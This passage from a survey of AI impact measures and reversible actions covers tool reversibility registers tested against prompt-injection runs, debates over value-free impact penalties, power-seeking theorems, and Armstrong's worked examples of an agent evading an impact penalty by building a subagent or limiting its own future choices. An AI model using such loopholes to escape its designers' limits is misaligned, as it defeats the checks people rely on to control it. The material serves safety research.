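| Undo from the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The first two scores are statistically indistinguishable, so the method saved a great deal of work without a measurable loss of quality. But the experiment did not test whether anyone could classify real tools correctly, because the simulated tools came with their classes already assigned.

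Kang and colleagues derive POLAR's reversibility scores from a search for a way back. For each tool, a person records which of five relations apply:

- another tool reverses it exactly;
- it can be reversed while some condition holds;
- another tool compensates for it at a loss;
- it uses up something irreplaceable;
- it affects someone outside the system.

When the agent proposes a sequence of calls, POLAR starts with the last one and searches for recorded inverses, checking any conditions against the current database. A compensating step scores

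w · (1 − loss),

where w is the curator's confidence in the entry. With w at 0.95, a step that loses 10 per cent scores 0.855 and passes the threshold of 0.80, while one that loses 20 per cent scores 0.76 and fails. Either of the last two relations gives a score of 0.

It is unclear whether the search itself helped. On airline tasks, no tool exactly reverses another, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. A version of POLAR that recognised only exact inverses therefore refused almost every change. This version raised one model's average reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and Kang and colleagues accept that they have not shown a benefit beyond blanket refusal. POLAR also never carries out the inverse sequences it finds, so the tests do not show whether those sequences would work.

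### A register of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi made the most detailed classification, which covers 536 tools on 20 servers. AI applications reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | 31 |
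| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery possible | Never act alone | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. The class can depend on how the agent uses a tool, since a database command may read or delete data. Any tool not in the register goes into R4. Waghmare and Sufi tested a version that requires approval for actions in classes R2 to R4.

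These classes are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the register, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Disagreement was greatest for restorable tools, where only one of 31 kept its class, compared with 30 of 34 in R4. Sufi made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches, so even the matches are not independent confirmation.

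Waghmare and Sufi tested when the classes would trigger an approval request by applying them to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, the data the agent read contained malicious instructions. The attack achieved its goal in 47 of these, and the researchers could trace 29 of those successes to a particular action. Their system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a rule of asking before every write would have caught 18.

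The system catches the extra 11 attacks because it assumes that fetching a web page can leak information, since the request itself can carry data out. Once the agent has read any data, the system asks for approval before every call that could send data to a recipient not on an approved list. If it treated web requests as ordinary reading, it too would catch 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. It therefore caught more attacks with almost no extra approval requests, but it did not achieve the reduction in interruptions that the researchers had hoped for.

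In one direct test of undo procedures, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved copy with both sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The same problem occurred in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created restored the original state but also lost a row that someone else had since added. Impact penalties that use the starting state as their baseline have the same weakness.

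Whether an action can be undone sometimes also depends on details that aren't clear from its name. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the classes in their register are correct, that recovery is generally reliable, or that using the system reduces harm in practice. The replay used old recordings, so it can't show how agents would have behaved after a refusal or whether people would have refused.

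### Classes, approvals and harms beyond repair

The approach moves judgement from the agent to whoever assigns the classes, and the three schemes disagree about an action as ordinary as sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Kang and colleagues give it a score of 0, and Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4. The right answer depends on whether the email contains a wrong meeting time or somebody's medical history. POLAR's rules even give a score of 0 to handing a customer over to a human agent, although that is often the safest thing to do.

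MCP lets the makers of a tool mark it as read-only or destructive, but its specification warns against trusting these marks unless the source is trustworthy. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the marks into their own classes, the results differed from the register for 118 of 481 tools. Relying on the marks would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the register required, and would have required approval for 41 that the register allowed to run without it. Neither list is known to be right. Putting a tool in too high a class causes unnecessary interruptions, while putting it in too low a class removes the protection without anyone noticing.

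Someone has to read each approval request, which limits how many an agent can make. In the replay, the agent would have asked about 1.6 times per ordinary run, and about 85 per cent of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded would have been interrupted at least once. Asking only about severe actions would have cut the requests from 1,904 to 1,087 but caught only 9 of the 29 attack actions. Saving copies of private files was meant to avoid some of the requests, but it removed only one from the ordinary runs. Most of those runs were customer-service tasks, so agents that mainly edit files might benefit more from saving copies.

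None of these studies measured whether people examine the requests or approve them out of habit. Kang and colleagues built a version of POLAR that asks for consent, but they had no reliable results for it. This version checks the customer's last three messages for words such as "sure" or "okay", so an answer to a different question could count as permission.

Undoing an agent's actions from outside also requires someone to notice the damage while a saved copy still exists, and the agent must not be able to alter that copy. Even then, restoring it recovers only what the software recorded. A refund three weeks later does not help a customer who needed the money for rent. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present reversibility as a supplement to limits on severity and authority. Their rules do not let an organisation choose a lower class for disclosures, so the only protection is to stop the message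 before it is sent.

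## Whether impact can be measured without knowing what people value

People who sort tools into classes by hand openly build their own judgement into the system. Researchers working on impact penalties hoped to rely on such judgement much less. Relative reachability weights every state equally, and AUP reduced damage in SafeLife using an auxiliary goal designed without reference to the patterns at risk. If such measures also work in ordinary surroundings, a designer can protect people's belongings without learning how much anyone values them. Critics reply that any usable measure already contains information about what people value, in the features that describe a state, the choice of auxiliary goals or the baseline.

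### A bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, made the critics' case with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and the robot will kick it in if it takes the fastest route. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about how much water the bucket holds, the robot can undo the kick by refilling the bucket from the pool. If they care about the salts, undoing it takes a lot of hard work. If they care about the exact molecules, nobody can undo it.

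Relative reachability depends on the same choice. Suppose a state records the robot's position and whether the bucket is full. The robot can refill the bucket after kicking it, so every state stays reachable and the all-or-nothing measure gives a deviation of 0. Now suppose a state records whether the bucket holds the original mixture, which the robot can't make. The same kick now makes half of the states unreachable, and the deviation is 0.5.

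The water in a bucket that a robot might kick over could be nothing special, or someone could have balanced its salts for an industrial process, or it could come from the last bath the owner's husband took before he died. Armstrong argued that the robot can't just leave every bucket alone, because almost every action does huge and irreparable harm by the standard of some possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. It has to kick over the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and doing so is worthwhile, and only people's preferences distinguish those cases from the others.

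Two readers tried to distinguish them without using preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that AUP might do so by itself. If a goal requires the mixture, spilling it lowers the attainable value by roughly the resources needed to make more, so the penalty would be larger for a mixture that takes more to replace. Donald Hobson proposed forbidding actions that predictably affect large amounts of energy, which would stop the robot from tipping out water that keeps a nuclear reactor from exploding. Both ideas deal fairly well with the industrial bucket, but neither protects the bathwater, because few goals require it and very little energy depends on it.

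Turner objected that AUP is meant to keep the agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want, and was never meant to work out what a minimal impact on people would be. A spilt bucket matters little by that standard, whoever owned it. One contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion, pointed out that an AI that was safe only in the sense of not causing catastrophes would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget, because it could still do any amount of lesser harm.

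### Toxic waste and accidental benefits

Lindner and colleagues gave an example closer to real engineering than the bucket, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and earns a reward proportional to the plant's production rate. The plant can use various reactions, each with different waste products. The designer adds a penalty for the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant stands idle.

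In an invented example, two reactions each earn a reward of 100. One releases 10 kg of mostly toxic waste and the other 50 kg of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, the toxic reaction scores 100 − 10λ and the harmless one 100 − 50λ. The system chooses the toxic reaction for every λ between 0 and 10. Above 10, both scores are negative and it shuts the plant down, so no value of λ makes it prefer the harmless reaction.

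A defender could fairly say that mass is an unusually crude measure and that nobody proposes it. AUP would penalise poisoning a river if some auxiliary goal needed clean water. But someone has to include such a goal, or describe the river in a way that makes a random goal likely to depend on clean water. Lindner and colleagues accept that a designer can express values through the auxiliary goals and their weights, but say that choosing these well for every possible state brings back the original problem, because the designer may leave something out.

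A penalty can also prevent good side effects. If the plant's controller found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Counting only lost options does not fully solve this. If the gas is permanently removed, every state in which it is still in the air becomes unreachable, and relative reachability counts those states as losses even if nobody wants them back. Amodei and colleagues conceded in 2016 that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes the passage.

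### When every action changes everything

One contributor to the discussion of pessimism argued that switching on any computer that does important work changes the physical world enormously. The computer gives off heat, which moves the surrounding air and eventually alters the weather. People then do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. An impact measure could therefore work only if it described the world much as people do when they judge it.

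Random auxiliary goals are especially vulnerable to this. In the ten-state room, half of them depended on the vase because the description contained little else. If the description included every air molecule, most goals would reward some arrangement of molecules, and few would depend noticeably on the vase.

The usual remedy is to use a coarser description, but even Armstrong and Levinstein's early proposal relied on some information about human values. They required their billions of variables to be "well-chosen". For example, they excluded the AI's own electricity consumption but allowed that of a whole region. They also suggested that the AI could assemble a set of goals likely to include everything people care about, then check that its presence made little difference to any of them.

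A designer could instead limit what the agent perceives, since two states that differ only in their air molecules look the same to an agent that can't see molecules. But a safe agent should be able to detect poisonous gas, even though people can't see it. Lindner and colleagues also noted that weather is chaotic even when described coarsely, and that an advanced agent might revise its own features to predict better, so the designer would no longer control them.

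An impact penalty's sensitivity to rare actions matters less, because penalising a robot for firing a weapon hardly interferes with its normal work. The penalty is harder to apply when ordinary movement changes the weather. Because weather is chaotic, a robot's walk can move a rain shower, which nobody minds, or cause a hurricane, which people would mind.

People deal with the unpredictable effects of their actions by holding one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. Applying the same rule to an agent might encourage it to act deliberately through effects that the rule ignores. Measures of what the agent can still achieve are less affected by chaos than measures of how much the world has changed. For example, breaking a vase makes it harder to achieve a goal that rewards having vases, whatever the weather does next. Such a measure detects the damage if its auxiliary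 goals concern vases, so someone still has to choose those goals.

Rohin Shah, quoted in the same discussion, described the difficulty as a conflict between three aims: being independent of human values, preventing every catastrophe, and being useful. He thought researchers working on impact measures had pursued the first two but had not yet addressed the resulting loss of usefulness.

### How much information a measure needs

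Krakovna accepted most of this criticism. In a 2019 reply to Armstrong (posted as Vika), she argued that an impact measure may use human preferences as long as it needs less information about them than learning people's values in general. The penalty weight λ can express how much the bucket matters compared with the task, so the designer sets it low if the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire. Weights on states or auxiliary goals can express how much the bucket's contents matter in themselves. Armstrong agreed, arguing that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact, so a measure needs only part of what each of them values.

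In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values. She was not sure that building some preferences into the measure would be easier than learning values in general. A separate low-impact term might still be easier for people to inspect than a single learned reward covering everything. A contributor to the pessimism discussion suspected that finding the right description would take about as much human input as value learning, and that the penalty would then be unnecessary.

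The bucket example shows that an impact measure needs some information about values, but not how much. In the earlier example of a room with thirty breakable objects, a complete account of someone's preferences would have to compare about a billion states, while the robot could learn which objects it may break from thirty yes-or-no answers. This shortcut works only if someone has already divided the room into objects and each answer holds whatever happens to the other objects.

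### Evidence in a lived-in room

Some of those answers may be available without asking anyone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, started from the fact that people have usually been acting in a room before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase in the middle of the floor is still intact, someone has probably been avoiding it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), turns this into a calculation about an imagined occupant, Alice:

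1. The designer lists features of a state, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights θ.
2. The algorithm assumes that Alice acted for a known number of steps before the robot arrived. She usually chose the action with the highest expected return, but chose almost at random when the returns were close.
3. For each θ, it adds up the probabilities of every past that could have led to the state s₀ that the robot now sees. The total is p(s₀ | θ).
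4. It looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, allowing for a prior guess about the weights.

The robot then maximises Alice's inferred reward plus λ times the reward the designer wrote. Here λ sets the weight on the task, whereas in an impact penalty it sets the weight on avoiding change.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between a route through the vase and one around it. If she doesn't care about the vase and picks at random, the vase survives with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If she cares and goes around it 95 per cent of the time, it survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. An intact vase is therefore about 600 times as likely if she cares. A carpet that looks the same however often she walks on it provides no such evidence, so the robot can still cross it.

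Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two penalties in small grids. One penalised any deviation from the features of the starting state. The other was relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

| Test | Deviation from the start | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Moving toy train | Breaks the train | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
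| Apples to pick, with no reward given | Picks none | Picks none | Picks apples |
| Train needs a battery, which the reward omits | Lets it run down | Lets it run down | Replaces the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

In the train test, the first penalty led the robot to break the train so that its position would stop changing. A penalty on change also can't reveal what people want, which RLSP tried to infer in the apple and battery tests. Two apples were already in a basket, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples there. In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so RLSP inferred that she wanted it to keep running. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because a battery would be missing if she had wanted to get rid of it.

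The last test reverses the advantage. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so the robot could learn nothing about her wishes from finding it intact, and walked through it. In this test, the robot knew where Alice had started. If it had considered every starting point equally likely, it would also have considered pasts in which she might have broken the vase. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that RLSP can similarly miss things that people value but did nothing to bring about. It would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, because people didn't put it there.

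The method also needs a model of how the environment works and a hand-written list of features. A feature for broken vases already includes part of the judgement that critics say a measure needs. The results also depend on the assumed length of Alice's stay. With 100 steps in the battery test, the algorithm could explain the observed state only if Alice had waited until the 98th step to load the train. It inferred little from such odd behaviour, and performance fell towards that of the original reward. Inferring tasks is also risky, since the robot might do what it infers Alice wants instead of what she has asked for.

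### Asking which things may change

Asking people directly avoids the guesswork but takes up their time. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the agent decide which questions are worth asking. The agent may change free features of the environment but not locked ones, and it treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. The agent asks about the task and its side effects, whereas the mentors described earlier advise on unfamiliar actions during learning.

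An agent can avoid asking about many unknown features. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. It could walk across a carpet, move one of two boxes, or go around the boxes and open a door. It would leave a third box and another door alone whatever the user said, so it doesn't ask about them. The algorithm finds the relevant features by working out the best plan with different sets of features locked. Here, it could skip 11 of the 16 sets because earlier plans already covered them.

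If the agent may ask only a few questions, it chooses those with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most value it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose a robot may ask one question, and it knows a safe route that takes 10 steps. Crossing the carpet would take 4 steps and moving a box would take 7, but it doesn't know whether either is allowed. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that crossing it is forbidden but moving the box was allowed, so the robot takes 10 steps instead of 7. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that moving it is forbidden but crossing the carpet was allowed, so the robot takes 10 steps instead of 4. The worst-case regret is 3 steps for the carpet question and 6 for the box question, so the robot should ask about the carpet.

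Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with 10 carpets each. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time, and its advantage over simpler methods grew when there were many relevant features. The computation can still grow exponentially with the number of relevant features. A shortcut that chooses poor questions makes the agent less efficient but no less safe, because the agent never changes an unknown feature without permission. The same researchers' later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers robots that start with no known safe route. Its method is designed to minimise the expected number of questions needed to find one or prove that none exists.

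The guarantee covers only the features on the list. If the list records where the bucket is but not what it contains, the robot may get permission to move it and still spill the bathwater. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents whose models omit the side effects and proposes learning from user feedback or changing the environment.

### Counting other people's prospects

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent can still do, which may differ from what other people can do. An agent that pockets the only key to a workshop keeps all its own options, but everyone else is locked out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead reward the agent for leaving others well placed. When its task ends in state s, it receives a bonus proportional to

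α₂ · Σ P(V) V(s),

where each V gives the return that someone else could expect from that state, P(V) is the probability that V is the right description of their interests, and the "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much they count.

In one test, two agents each had to make a box, and both needed the same key. When α₂, the weight the first agent gave to the second agent's return, was below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key and earned −24, while the second could not finish and earned −123. With α₂ between 0.011 and 1, the first agent took one extra step to return the key, and the second agent's return rose to −33. The threshold is low because the extra step lowers the first agent's return by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90. With α₂ above 1, the first agent waited and let the second use the key first, which favoured the second agent instead of the first but did not improve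 their total return.

In another test, one agent received −20 whenever someone crossed its garden. With a modest coefficient, the acting agent walked around the garden, but with a coefficient of 10 it built a fence, which lowered its reward by 50 and forced a third agent to take a longer route. The designer therefore has to decide both what each person's interests are and how much they count. Different people's returns may not be on comparable scales. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not address where realistic estimates of V would come from. They also warn that an agent may delay finishing its task to avoid the penalty for having harmed others.

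This approach needs more information about people than the penalties do, and it can encourage help as well as prevent harm. One variant rewards the agent only for avoiding losses. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. With the standard bonus, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. With a bonus based on the worst-off agent, it reduces the longest distance between the doll and any of the others. With the losses-only bonus, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

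### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence that impact can be measured without knowing what people value comes from SafeLife, where AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks using an arbitrary goal. But the agent saw a board of cells, and the hidden score also measured disturbance to cells, so the designers had already left out details such as air molecules. The tests also included no green patterns that looked alike but differed in value, so they could not show whether AUP handles a difference like the one between ordinary water and a dead man's bathwater.

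An experiment on the dispute would need such pairs, along with many constantly changing irrelevant details. The objects in each pair would behave identically and differ only in a clue, such as a label or signs of careful storage. Researchers could give each method 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 human answers and have other people judge the results. If an impact penalty with 10 answers did as well as general value learning with 1,000, the defenders would be right that it needs much less information. If both needed about the same number, the penalty would add little. The researchers would have to fix λ without looking at those judgements, unlike in the early gridworld tests.

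A language model could be another source of answers, because its training text contains a lot about what people treasure and throw away. Someone would need to check its answers with the people affected, whereas one of the researchers checked Waghmare and Sufi's AI-assisted register of tools. A label naming the owner of the bathwater in the bucket might be enough for a language model to advise against kicking it. If the owner has left no label and told nobody, the robot would have to ask.

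## Whether a capable agent could satisfy the penalty and still do great harm

The robot at the pool spills the bathwater because its measure of impact leaves out something that a person cares about, though the robot isn't looking for such gaps. A more capable agent, choosing among far more plans, would tend to find them, because a harmful plan scores higher if the measure doesn't count the harm. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how highly capable agents would reason and choose, therefore require an impact measure to work not only in small grids but also when an optimiser searches for whatever the measure fails to count.

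### A measure that survives a search

*Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on the AI alignment website Arbital, imagines an AI tasked with painting every car pink. The AI might do this with microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. An impact penalty should rule out that plan, but the best remaining plan may be a similar one that the penalty misses because its definition of impact is flawed. The more a perfect measure of impact would restrict the AI, the more the AI gains by finding flaws in an imperfect one.

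The measure also has to keep its meaning when the agent's model of the world changes. If a designer defines impact as the total distance that atoms move, compared with a world where the agent does nothing, and the agent later describes matter in terms of quarks, its model may contain no atoms, and the measure returns zero for every action. Counting the variables that an action affects fails in the opposite way. Most actions affect only a few variables in a simple model, but once the agent learns better physics, it sees that every action slightly disturbs every particle it can ever influence. All actions then incur the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the agent's choice. In both cases the penalty restrains the agent during training but stops doing so later, perhaps when the agent is already too capable for anyone to shut down.

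Even a measure of distance that worked in every model would leave problems. An AI told to cure cancer while keeping the world as close as possible to the inaction baseline might offset the lives it saves by killing enough people to keep the death rate constant. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or take control of the weather so that its later actions no longer disturb it. A designer could exempt the consequences of the finished task from the penalty, but if the task were to paint cars pink, this would also exempt paint that goes on replicating. To exempt drivers noticing their pink cars but not the replicating paint, the designer seems to need the judgements about good and bad that the measure was meant to avoid.

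Arbital also warns against penalties with a denominator that can approach zero, because the agent might spend all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. AUP's denominator could become very small. Turner acknowledged the general danger in 2018 but thought his version was safe.

Even if no measure can separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones, a measure might still detect large effects and list them for the operators to approve. This would need less information about values, but would fail if an agent could hide a large effect from the measure.

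### The case for penalising gains in power

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) opens by requiring that no clever strategy should evade the measure. It tries to meet this requirement by measuring changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Every action moves particles, but making one paperclip changes that ability far less than turning the planet into paperclips. This first version of AUP used every goal that a computer program could express, giving more weight to simpler ones. It took the effect of making one paperclip as its unit of impact and gave the agent a fixed budget of those units.

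Turner proved that an action which changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal must also change how well it could achieve at least one other goal. An agent therefore can't improve its position without affecting the auxiliary goals. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the penalty, and a small change in one goal with little weight would satisfy the theorem.

In a later series of posts called Reframing Impact, Turner argued that the measure might not have to catch everything. People can recover from most damage if they keep control of their future, since with time, energy and resources they can still build much of what they value. When an agent with a badly chosen goal takes control from them, it is usually because control helps with that goal, not because it wants to harm them. If gaining power brought a large enough penalty, the agent would lose its main reason to cause a catastrophe,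 even if nobody had told it what people value.

Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly through the pursuit of power. It excludes goals that value harm directly and allows for exceptions, such as an AI that triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. Assuming the conjecture is true, Turner put the chance that pursuing a goal without gaining power would prevent catastrophe at 85 per cent. He was less confident that a simple formula could capture this idea.

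Krakovna doubted the conjecture. An AI that designs viruses in a laboratory could cause a pandemic by letting one escape, without gaining any power. Nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world either.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes power-seeking theorems as attempts to formalise instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals will seek power because it is useful for all of those goals. Turner and several colleagues produced the best-known results in 2021.

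Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it is shut down, which is one final state. If it goes right, it can choose among three other final states. Its goal gives each of the four states a random reward, drawn in the same way for each. Every state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so a patient agent does best by going right for three quarters of the possible goals. With 99 states on the right, the share rises to 99 per cent.

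By the general theorem, if one set of options contains a copy of a smaller set, then for most reward functions an optimal policy goes towards the larger set. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and rearrange which states receive which rewards, at least half of the resulting versions favour the larger set or are indifferent. Staying switched on and acquiring resources usually keep more options open, so they tend to be optimal.

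The result assumes an MDP with this kind of symmetry and an agent that follows an optimal policy. It concerns the share of all reward functions that favour power, and designers don't choose reward functions at random. Breaking the vase, for example, reduces the delivery robot's options but is optimal under the reward the designer wrote. Turner and Tadepalli extended the results in 2022 to many agents that aren't optimal, including some that settle for a good enough outcome. The extension requires only that changing a parameter, such as the goal, can steer the agent to many different outcomes.

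These theorems support the claim that penalising power addresses a real incentive. They don't show that most catastrophes come from seeking power, or that a formula such as AUP measures power correctly.

### A second robot

AUP measures how well the agent itself could achieve the auxiliary goals. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, argued that an agent could get around the penalty by building a second agent, or subagent, and letting it gain power instead.

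His clearest example comes from an earlier post, *Appendix*. A robot in a long corridor earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which stands for becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button that can be reached only by teleporting.

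At the start, the robot is two moves from a teleporter, so it could reach the red button in three. If the button is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, the attainable value is 100 × 0.9³, or 72.9. Moving one step closer to the teleporter would raise this to 81, and moving one step away would lower it to 65.6. Both changes incur a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. The penalty works as intended here, although the robot takes longer to travel down the corridor.

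Now put the parts for a second robot within reach:

1. The first robot builds the second one beside it. The first robot's quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter itself, so its attainable value stays at 72.9 and it incurs no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to stay out of the way at first, so that switching it on makes no difference to how soon the first robot could reach the red button.
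3. The first robot then does nothing, for ever. The second walks into an alcove, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button.

The third step relies on the stepwise inaction baseline. If the agent's latest action is to do nothing, the penalty is |Q(s, ∅) − Q(s, ∅)| = 0, whatever the second robot does. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that this defeats every deviation measure, at least in a world without chance events, because there is no difference left to measure.

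With many auxiliary goals, the first two steps take more care. Suppose the first agent can attain a value of 10 for some goal, and an obedient team of robots would raise that to 50. Building such a team would incur a penalty based on the change of 40. The agent can instead program the robots to help or obstruct it, whenever it pursues that goal, by just enough to keep the value at 10, so the measured change is zero. Since the agent never pursues the goal, the robots spend their time on the original task. In Armstrong's most extreme version, the first agent sits in a box inside the second agent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

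### How the baseline and the measure change the result

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the penalty doesn't vanish when the agent stops acting. Armstrong tested the remaining penalty in another grid. The robot starts eight moves from a red button and incurs a penalty whenever it could reach that button in fewer than eight. The safe route to the blue button takes 28 moves. A second robot can go there directly in nine, passing close to the red button without penalty, because the measure depends only on how soon the *first* robot could press it. If building the second robot takes ten turns, building it and sending it to the blue button takes 19. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan is worth 0.135, compared with 0.052 for the safe route.

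The penalty still restricts the second robot somewhat. If that robot's route crossed the red button, the first robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, and this would count as an increase in the first robot's abilities. The limit on what the agent could do has therefore become a weaker limit on its subagent's actions.

Relative reachability holds up better with this baseline because it penalizes the loss of reachable states, so the first agent has to keep its own options open. If the second robot had no legs and the first gave up its own, the first could no longer reach the red button and would incur a penalty. The first also could not avoid the penalty for a broken vase by having the second robot break it, since states with an intact vase would be unreachable either way. But relative reachability does not limit gains in power, so an agent can satisfy it while commanding an obedient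 and very powerful subagent.

Armstrong also considered a measure called "twenty billion questions", which compares a large number of facts about the world, much as he and Levinstein had proposed. The measure does not refer to the agent's own abilities, so a change in those facts counts the same whichever robot causes it.

| Measure | Does a subagent defeat it with stepwise inaction? | With inaction from the start? |
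|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| AUP | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong worked out these loopholes by hand rather than observing them in a trained agent. A large set of auxiliary goals would make a suitable subagent harder to design. But a capable agent would have many more actions to choose from, and it would only need to reduce the penalty below that of other useful plans, not to zero.

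The first robot could exploit the loophole alone. If it could disable its own ability to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without penalty, because it would never be able to turn towards the button. Any penalty based on what an agent could do later has this loophole if the agent can restrict its own later choices.

### Attempts at repair

An obvious repair is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but the designer would then have to define a subagent, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could. Instead of sending a second robot to the blue button, the first robot might roll a boulder towards it. A machine whose program rules out turning towards the red button can no more decide to do so than the boulder can, so it is hard to say whether that machine is a subagent.

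Inaction rollouts are more promising, because they would include what the subagent does after the agent stops acting. A reply to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that the designer could choose auxiliary goals that any subagent would certainly affect. One such goal rewards every state except the one that existed before the subagent. Building the subagent would then incur a penalty.

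Armstrong answered that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an ordinary inaction baseline from the moment the agent builds the subagent, so the weaker protection in the last column of the table applies. He added that a penalty isn't enough, because the designer will have set λ low enough for the agent to do something useful, and building a subagent could still incur a smaller penalty than any safe and useful action.

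Turner tried a more radical change in 2020, replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task reward. An agent seeks power in order to earn more of that reward, so a penalty on becoming better able to earn it should remove the motive directly. With V(s) as the most task reward the agent could earn from state s, the penalty became

λ · max(E[V after the action] − E[V after doing nothing], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

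The denominator is what the agent loses by waiting one step. It keeps the penalty from becoming negligible when the agent is already so powerful that further gains are small.

An agent can get round this formula too by building a subagent. It programs the subagent to restrain the agent for one turn before starting the task if construction finishes on time. If construction finishes a turn late, the subagent starts at once. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so the penalty is zero throughout. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty.

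The formula also fails to penalise harm that doesn't involve power. Krakovna noted that the AI in the virus laboratory would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but none for causing a pandemic. Turner compared the underlying idea to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips without increasing the factory's capacity. Shah questioned whether this idea was clear, asking if the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to a better source of steel.

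Turner replied to the general pessimism that several supposedly fatal problems with AUP had turned out to be correctable design choices. He thought this one probably would too, but conceded that it had survived every revision, which was some evidence that it was harder. None of these repairs closes the loophole while still limiting the agent's power.

### When the penalty is only a training signal

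Both Turner's case and Armstrong's attack assume an agent that tries to maximise its penalised reward. Turner came to doubt this assumption. In a 2021 AXRP interview, he said that very few objectives would lead an AI to choose a non-catastrophic outcome if it ranked all possible outcomes and picked the best. He also doubted that maximising an objective describes people well.

He has since added a note to the copy of *Towards a New Impact Measure* on his website, warning that the post treats reward as specifying a goal. He now considers this a serious misconception and argues that, in many training methods, reward works more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the system.

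The delivery robot shows the difference. Suppose a common kind of algorithm trains a neural network to choose the robot's route. After each run, it adjusts the network by an amount proportional to

(reward − average reward) × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely).

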